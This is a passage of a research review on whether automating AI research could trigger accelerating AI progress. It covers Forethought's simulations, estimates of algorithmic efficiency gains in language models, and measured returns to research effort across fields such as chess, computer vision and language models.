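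While estimating r, Forethought gives an example in which r starts at 1.7 and the limit is ten tenfold improvements away, so r falls by 0.17 with each one. It drops below 1 after about four. The table shows how the pace of progress, in doublings per month, would change under the model's rule with a parallel penalty of 0.3.

| Improvement so far | r | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.70 | 1 |
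| 100 times | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 times | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 100 million times | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 10 billion times | 0 | progress stops |

Progress speeds up until software is roughly 13,000 times as efficient as it was at the start, then slows down, returning to its starting pace at about the seventh factor of ten. So most of the improvement comes at or above the starting pace, even though r is below 1 for more than half of it.

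The acceleration is modest, since the pace only doubles at its peak. If r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, the same rule gives a peak less than a fifth above the starting pace. In the typical simulated case, then, almost all the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, and the feedback mainly stops that gain from fading quickly.

### How far away is the limit?

Forethought estimates the distance to the limit in two steps, first up to the efficiency of human learning and then beyond it. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning. If training the first AI that can fully replace AI researchers takes 10^28 operations, that AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for errors in both figures, Davidson and Houlden put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

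For the second step, they list ways learning could be more efficient than it is in humans and guess how much each might add.

| Possible gain over human learning | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than fits into a human life | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100 |
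| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3–10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Copies that share thoughts directly instead of through language | 3–10 |

The largest item relies on a rule of thumb that language models learn most efficiently when they see about 20 words or word fragments per parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. By this rule the brain is enormously undertrained, though it may follow a different rule.

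Multiplied together, the factors give a gain of four to fourteen orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten because fourteen seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between six and sixteen orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as six to sixteen years of AI progress at the recent rate.

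The first three rows of the table are about data, and at the upper end they account for more than half of the fourteen factors of ten. If the supply of data stopped growing, some of those gains would be out of reach, so better algorithms alone would have less room to improve than the full total.

Forethought raises the objection that no recorded gain comes close to this size. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and it found no gain much larger than that over any period. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because it is about reaching an old level of ability with less compute. Forethought's limit is about getting more ability from the same compute, and Davidson and Houlden expect much more room for improvement there.

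### What the simulations give

The model also needs a starting speed, for which Davidson and Houlden draw on another team's survey of five AI researchers. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would advance if 30 fast AI systems replaced each human, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. If half of recent progress came from software, the average answer implies that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

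Their own equation multiplies the pace by 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they crowd one another and share the same compute for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, because speed causes no crowding. They settled on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. They assume software has recently been doubling every three months, so at the median it would double about every eleven days after the takeover.

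The simulations draw these numbers at random from wide ranges, with r starting anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought reports a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41% and 12%. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as recently and might be ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radical change in how AI works.

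These "years" count all recent progress, half of which came from growing compute. Software alone must therefore improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. The median initial speed-up, a factor of 8, is enough if r stays near 1 for a while. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve twenty times as fast as before, averaged over the year. For most starting speeds, that requires r to stay above 1 for a long time and the limit to be more than ten orders of magnitude away.

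One variant of the model begins earlier, with AI that only assists researchers and improves gradually. Davidson and Houlden start it with a higher r, 1.7 at the median, and place the limit three orders of magnitude further away, because more of the easy ideas remain. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. So the three-year forecast is much less sensitive to the assumptions about r and the limit than the ten-year forecast.

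All of this holds the stock of chips fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for growth in chip production alone. These processes can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the feedback between research sectors and the feedback through the economy, where higher output funds more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. An r below 1 for software would therefore rule out acceleration from software alone, but not acceleration of AI progress as a whole.

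### Why past data cannot locate the bend

Assuming that r falls by equal steps is convenient, but no evidence supports this over other patterns. Forethought acknowledges that returns might worsen much sooner, perhaps because large improvements need enormous experiments, or might stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

How r falls greatly affects the peak pace. Suppose again that r starts at 1.7, the limit is ten factors of ten away and the parallel penalty is 0.3. If r falls by equal steps, the pace peaks at twice its starting level. If r stays at 1.7 for nine factors of ten and then collapses, the peak is about thirteen times the starting level. If r drops below 1 after two factors of ten, the peak is only 1.4 times that level. Because r starts at 1.7 in all three cases, we couldn't tell them apart even by measuring r perfectly today.

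A long record would help only if it covered enough of the curve. Epoch AI has documented about a hundredfold improvement for GPT-2's level of ability. Over that range, equal steps would lower r only from 1.7 to 1.36, and the measurements are much too rough to detect that change. The same difficulty arises with any growth that eventually levels off. In the standard S-shaped curve, something that has reached 1% of its final size is growing only 1% more slowly than it would with no limit.

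Ord argues more generally that whether growth runs away depends on how ability relates to improvement at every level of ability, and that strong returns in one range can make up for weak returns in another. He concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth unless we already know the form of the equation. He still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for it, and he recommends tracking how returns have changed, which would at least show whether r has begun to fall.

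### Can the equation bear the weight?

Even without a limit, Jones's equation may not apply to research by millions of AI systems. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The equation also implies that progress could be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers worked at the same time. Trammell considers this implausible because some steps have to wait for others.

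Ord objects to the form of the equation. Economists raise A to a power because it is convenient, but under that form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. Under other plausible forms, growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. This happens, for example, if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Ord admits that even mild crowding or harder ideas could change this result.

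His more important objection concerns what he calls the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to produce better researchers who can begin on the next one. In the equation this happens instantly, but a better training method produces better AI researchers only after somebody has used it to train a model. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example with r at 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes about eight days, so the researchers who are supposed to make that discovery would still be in training.

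Ord shows that if generation time has a minimum, progress can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. If each generation also improves by a constant percentage, he expects progress to accelerate as machines replace people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near a limit. Hardly anyone expects infinite progress, so the important question is how early the minimum would begin to slow progress.

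Forethought answers this with a variant where developers use some of their improvements to shorten training instead of making models more capable. Each time progress doubles in speed, training has to take half as long, which takes one extra doubling of software. The chance of three years of progress in one year then stays at about 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year changes by only a percentage point or two. This is a good reply as long as developers can keep using ordinary efficiency gains to shorten training. It doesn't answer Ord's worry that training time will reach a minimum, because the variant doesn't include one.

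Progress can be rapid without continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped speeding it up, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Guesses in, guesses out

When Forethought posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader also complained that much of the estimated initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI laboratories, and that the paper didn't justify its parallel penalty. People who saw only the percentages might think they rested on much more evidence than they did.

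Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions down lets other people replace them with their own. He admitted that the guess about learning algorithms was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain and asked others to review the results. He also agreed that the range for the limit should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

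He thought the paper contained some evidence about how large an explosion might be. Ten years of AI progress would require about a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, which is large compared with anything seen in machine learning, and he thought r might well fall below 1 along the way. The interviews also turned up several major improvements beyond the brain, when they could have turned up none.

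The reader is right about the upper end of the forecast. The 18% chance of ten years of progress in one depends heavily on how far away the limit is, and Davidson doesn't defend the range he used for that distance. The 57% chance of three years of progress in one depends less on the limit and more on the initial speed-up. In the model, halving the initial speed-up doubles the time that everything afterward takes. The evidence for the size of that speed-up is mostly researchers' opinions about working conditions none of them had experienced.

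## How fast have AI algorithms improved, and what were the gains made of?

Forecasts of AI research need an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown so far. Hernandez and Brown measured this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

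Language models are harder to measure this way. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a few years, so few models from different years have both known compute and scores on the same test. Researchers therefore rely mostly on statistical estimates, which differ by up to a factor of ten.

### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The score was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. They fitted an equation of this form:

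loss = A / (N^α × e^(at)) + B / (D^β × e^(bt))

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The first term is the error from too small a model, and the second is the error from too little text. Both a and b would be zero if methods never improved. Later models did better than earlier ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and the compute this saved can be calculated from the fitted values of a and b. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

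The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's review of the evidence that this objection may be devastating. The researcher Parker Whitfill says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The review also gathers later estimates from Aaron Scher, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from a second team that included Ho. All three mostly reflect pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's own best guess also covers the later stages, though he says it might change from day to day.

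| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho's second team, main method | 6 times | 2–50 (95%) |
| Scher | 20 times | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from having few data points. One common method is to find models with similar scores and draw a line through their training compute over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

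The estimates also measure different things. Ho's first team scored models on how well they predicted ordinary text, while later estimates rely mostly on benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as maths or coding. Developers can choose training data that helps with those tests, so the measured rate rises even if some of the gain doesn't carry over to other work. Later stages of training bring further gains, which outsiders can hardly measure because companies publish little about the compute involved. On some science and maths tests, early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained as much as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute.

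Ho still finds a gain of several times a year plausible, because quite different methods support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Comparisons like this suggest a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency, which can improve at a different rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running dozens of models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest available price. Their measure therefore includes the cost of long reasoning, even when a model is cheap per word.

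Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips, and some from companies accepting lower profits. To remove the effect of lower profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep prices close to costs. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they were left with a drop of about threefold a year, which they attributed to algorithms.

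How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends heavily on the score. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

The threefold figure matches Ho's first estimate for training, but this may be a coincidence. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), attributes most of the fall in prices to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. When the best models improve, the small models trained on their output improve too, and reach scores that used to require a larger model. If he is right, prices fell partly because companies kept training bigger models to distill.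 If training compute were fixed, the models being distilled could improve only through better algorithms or data.

### Taking a modern model apart

At Ho's original rate, training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which discoveries were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

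The most valuable of these changes was rescaling the numbers passing through the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it, which made training 1.87 times as efficient. A better rule for updating parameters gave a factor of 1.67, and a new way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Other changes made little difference. For instance, the choice between common schedules for shrinking the size of each update changed efficiency by less than 5%.

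Even these figures overstate the total gain. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes implies that together they would make training 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare the experiment to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

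The changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold at this small scale. They then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better data, better methods for splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

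### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team trained models of several sizes. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer, where C is training compute. If a transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times, as much to reduce this loss by the same factor. So every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage by about 2.4.

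That advantage was about 8-fold in small runs and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at the scale of 2017. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so the later refinements helped by nearly the same factor at every scale.

The second change that mattered more at scale corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the team that trained the Chinchilla model found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The table shows what each change contributes at the scale of 2023, when a typical notable model took about 10^22 operations to train.

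| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap may come from better data, smaller ideas that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over ten years.

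These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and its training took at least 10,000 times less compute than the 2023 scale in the table. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, though the two changes would still account for most of the gain in either case. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might scale better if they had been studied as much. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice.

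Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues may have erred in the other direction by giving mixture-of-experts a constant factor of 2. Two other research teams found gains that grow with scale, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. If they are right, scale matters even more, but mixture-of-experts must be added as a third important idea.

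### How much was better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better text. Epoch AI's review argues that those gains may account for most of the improvement. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. The review cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and AI-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and that they spend billions of dollars on data.

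Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold. Making both changes improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too, combining results from separate experiments would exaggerate progress.

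Careful data selection may matter less for larger models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with nearly everything. Patel and Han also used fairly easy multiple-choice tests in English. Models trained on a collection that included code, patents and legal opinions did worse on these tests than models trained on older web pages, though the collection might have helped with other work. They also stress that many improvements in model design made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, a benefit that no small experiment can measure.

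Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. An experiment that starts with GPT-2 in 2019 leaves out the largest gain in the table above, the switch to the transformer, because GPT-2 was already one. In both studies, later changes to the model reduced the compute needed only a few-fold at small scale.

Byrnes likewise thinks the gain from core training algorithms since 2018 is probably less than tenfold, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. As a check, he uses nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from data, 5-fold from algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the code to the chips. He guessed these figures to match the total, and says he is not an expert. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics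 of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attribute a much larger gain to algorithms, reporting a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss.

### What smooth progress can tell us about the idea tree

A steady halving every eight months need not reflect a steady supply of ideas. If researchers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then discovered nothing more, while training compute grew about fourfold a year, each year's model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin. Byrnes points out that Ho's method would have recorded the widening margin as continuing algorithmic progress.

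Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case, with a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that differ only in scale. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

If this explains most of the record, then the record contains only two or three large discoveries, far too few to estimate how many others remain. The next idea as good as the transformer might come next year or not for decades. A smooth curve would look the same either way until compute stopped growing.

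Efficiency would also have improved more slowly if training runs had not grown. Using an earlier version of the same estimates, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed size would still have come from the switch to the transformer.

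Growth in compute can also make new ideas easier to discover, because an idea that helps only in large runs is hard to notice before anyone can afford such a run. For example, Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the old advice did little harm in smaller runs, and because finding the mistake required many expensive runs.

This evidence doesn't show that progress would be slow if compute stopped growing now, because laboratories could still train at today's scale, where a new idea that works best in large runs would deliver its full benefit at once. Forethought adds that large runs may make more kinds of ideas possible than small runs did. If so, slow progress at small scale is a poor guide to progress at large scale. Ho suspects that such ideas are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but he accepts that much more capable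 AI researchers might find them.

Ho observes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that many past improvements in data look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and seeing which did best.

The public record may also miss many discoveries. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by attempting tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. He guessed that together they amount to about fourfold a year, which suggests that useful ideas are still plentiful.

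Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that each now spends more time waiting for the others, and rewrites its code to restore the old rate of use. The engineers may record an algorithmic improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips should not count it as a further gain. Only the companies have the data to settle this.

Older fields offer some evidence that algorithms improve through many small steps. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go and several other computing problems, in which algorithms mostly improved gradually and contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did. Grace warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure the problems where progress is fast.

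These disagreements directly affect estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because r compares growth in efficiency with growth in effort. Efficiency doubles 1.6 times a year if it grows threefold annually and 3.3 times if it grows tenfold, so the higher estimate makes the same research look twice as productive. But if larger training runs produced most of those doublings, research produced fewer of them, and r is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate on its own, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

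## What returns to AI research effort have been measured?

If AI systems did all AI research, whether progress kept accelerating would depend largely on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their error ranges include 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate rather than fade.

### Dividing two growth rates

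The usual method is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Under the Jones equation, this ratio equals r as long as efficiency grows at a steady rate:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

Computer-vision algorithms doubled in efficiency about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the same whether effort is measured per year or as a total so far, because both double at the same pace when effort grows exponentially.

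The method assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate (a steady state). If progress was slowing during the period, the method overestimates r, because easy ideas produced some progress that the growth in effort could not have sustained. If progress was speeding up, it underestimates r. Cunningham and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for the past, because algorithms have improved fairly smoothly, but they expect it to fail if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

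### Chess, where the records are good

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually complete records. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each new version gains. Doubling computing time adds about 99 rating points, so researchers can convert rating gains into efficiency gains. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes.

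Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this assumes a steady state. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to fit the whole equation without that assumption. They estimated a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that, so under the fitted equation its progress was slowing as the easy improvements ran out. Dividing average efficiency growth by average growth in testing therefore overstated r almost threefold.

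The data also provide some evidence that testing drives progress. If testing had no effect, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 1 time in 250. But developers may run more tests when the program looks easy to improve, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that.

They found much weaker evidence when they reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy. Their estimate of r, 0.25, was close to the original, but by the usual statistical standards they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three years for estimating λ and β separately. These data alone are weak evidence that researchers cause progress, though economists may have other good reasons to believe it.

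### Four fields with one data point each

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. A single average cannot determine λ and β, so they began with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it to those that fitted the data. Their initial 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5.

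Erdil and colleagues' central estimates were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 1.08 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and 3.54 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The SAT solver estimate has a weak basis because it relies on a sentence in another paper's abstract, which states that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with Moore's law to infer that better algorithms doubled performance every two years.

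Forecasters disagree about which field's estimate to weight most. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Eth and Davidson rely more on computer vision because it is closer to the systems that might automate AI research. Both reasons are sensible, but the estimates for the two fields fall on opposite sides of 1.

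Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 1 to 4. They use Erdil and colleagues' results and a survey by Sherry and Thompson, in which the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. Dividing that rate by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, roughly 7% a year, gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that this relies on questionable assumptions.

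Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Most of the measured gains concern training, but the same years also brought better ways to use a finished model, such as giving it tools, and faster ways to run it. They think counting these could raise r by up to a factor of two, and suggest that new abilities which efficiency figures miss could plausibly double it again. The two adjustments in full would raise their starting value for computer vision from 1.4 to 5.6. These gains are real, but nobody has measured how much they raise r, so the range of 1 to 4 is partly a judgement.

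### Language models, counted two ways

Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to language models in 2025, measuring effort by the number of published papers. They found an r of 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, the only one of their three ranges that lies entirely above 1. For computer vision they found 1.26, somewhat below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues had found by counting authors. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is too wide to show whether r is above or below 1.

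They also gathered figures for a second method, which measures research effort at OpenAI directly. A laboratory's research depends on both people and computing power, so the growth of effort is a weighted average of the growth in each. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an extra dollar adds as much to research when spent on chips as when spent on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues show that in this case each input's weight equals its share of the budget.

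Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at 0.67. OpenAI's compute grew at a rate of 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew at 1.1. These are continuous growth rates, which correspond to growing 3.7-fold, 2.3-fold and threefold a year. The calculation is:

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This is about half the value that papers gave for the same technology. The weights hardly affect r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range Ho and Whitfill consider plausible for compute, 0.59 to 0.75. The rate of efficiency growth matters far more. Ho's later best guess of tenfold a year would raise r to 2.0, and the ends of his 80% range, twofold and fiftyfold, would give 0.6 and 3.4.

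Two papers from 2026 reach similar values of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all roughly triple each year, which makes r about 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86. In his model, an r above 1 is only one of two conditions for acceleration. His efficiency figure mainly covers running models, not training them, and he counts only staff as effort. Including compute at Ho and Whitfill's weights would lower his r to 0.8.

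| Source | What improved | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
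| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | Several | none given | about 1–4 (judgement) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figures | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |
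| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Laboratories' staff and compute | about 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Language models | Laboratories' staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The estimates in the table are not all independent, so the many that fall slightly above 1 are not all separate confirmations. Eth and Davidson build on Erdil and colleagues' results, the computer-vision rows describe the same field, and the last three rows use similar staff figures. Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which give a median r of 1.2, also start from computer vision.

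### Which way the errors point

Several flaws in the data bias estimates of r in known directions, some upward and some downward. Researchers overestimate r if they underestimate how fast effort grew, because they attribute the same progress to less work, and they underestimate r if they underestimate how fast efficiency grew.

Counting papers leaves out people who train models at companies without publishing. The value of 1.89 for language models implies that papers less than doubled each year, while OpenAI's staff more than doubled. If unpublished work grew faster than published work, the estimate based on papers is too high.

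Borrowed ideas cause the opposite error in estimates based on laboratories. Transformers use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI benefits from that research without funding it. Suppose a new field grows from 10 researchers to 100 while efficiency rises eightfold. Effort has doubled 3.3 times and efficiency three times, so r is 0.9. But if the field also depends on a neighbouring field that grew from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, total effort has only about doubled, and r is 2.8. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the laboratories, which would make r higher than the laboratory figures suggest.

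Adding every neighbouring field would also be a mistake, since most computer-vision papers contribute nothing to language models. Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the big companies may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they work in very large training runs. If so, the narrow count is more accurate. Erdil and colleagues would like to choose the measure of effort that best predicts progress, but in most fields no measure predicts it noticeably better than assuming that effort has no effect.

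Staff numbers can overstate or understate the growth of research effort. A company that triples its staff may have hired mostly salespeople, in which case research effort grew more slowly than staff and the true r is higher than estimated. The same is true if later recruits are less able than earlier ones. Staff numbers also leave out research done by AI systems. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this use because they don't know how much of the budget it accounts for, and they think it was probably still small. As it grows, any estimate that counts only people and experiments will overstate r.

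The efficiency data are just as limited. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was constant, though they think reasoning models may have sped it up. Using only an average rate can distort estimates of r, which for Stockfish would have been about 2.4 instead of 0.83. Nobody knows whether language models would show a similar gap if equally detailed records existed.

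Most estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run. The figures for reinforcement learning instead measure how much experience a program needs to learn. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research on running models more cheaply has the same returns as research on training them. They also say that most estimates ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, which makes r too low. But all the estimates for AI come from years when compute was growing quickly, and r would probably be lower if compute were fixed.

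These errors do not fully cancel out. The evidence is compatible with an r of 0.7 or 2, and a more complex analysis of the same data would not narrow that range much.

### Why exam scores cannot measure returns

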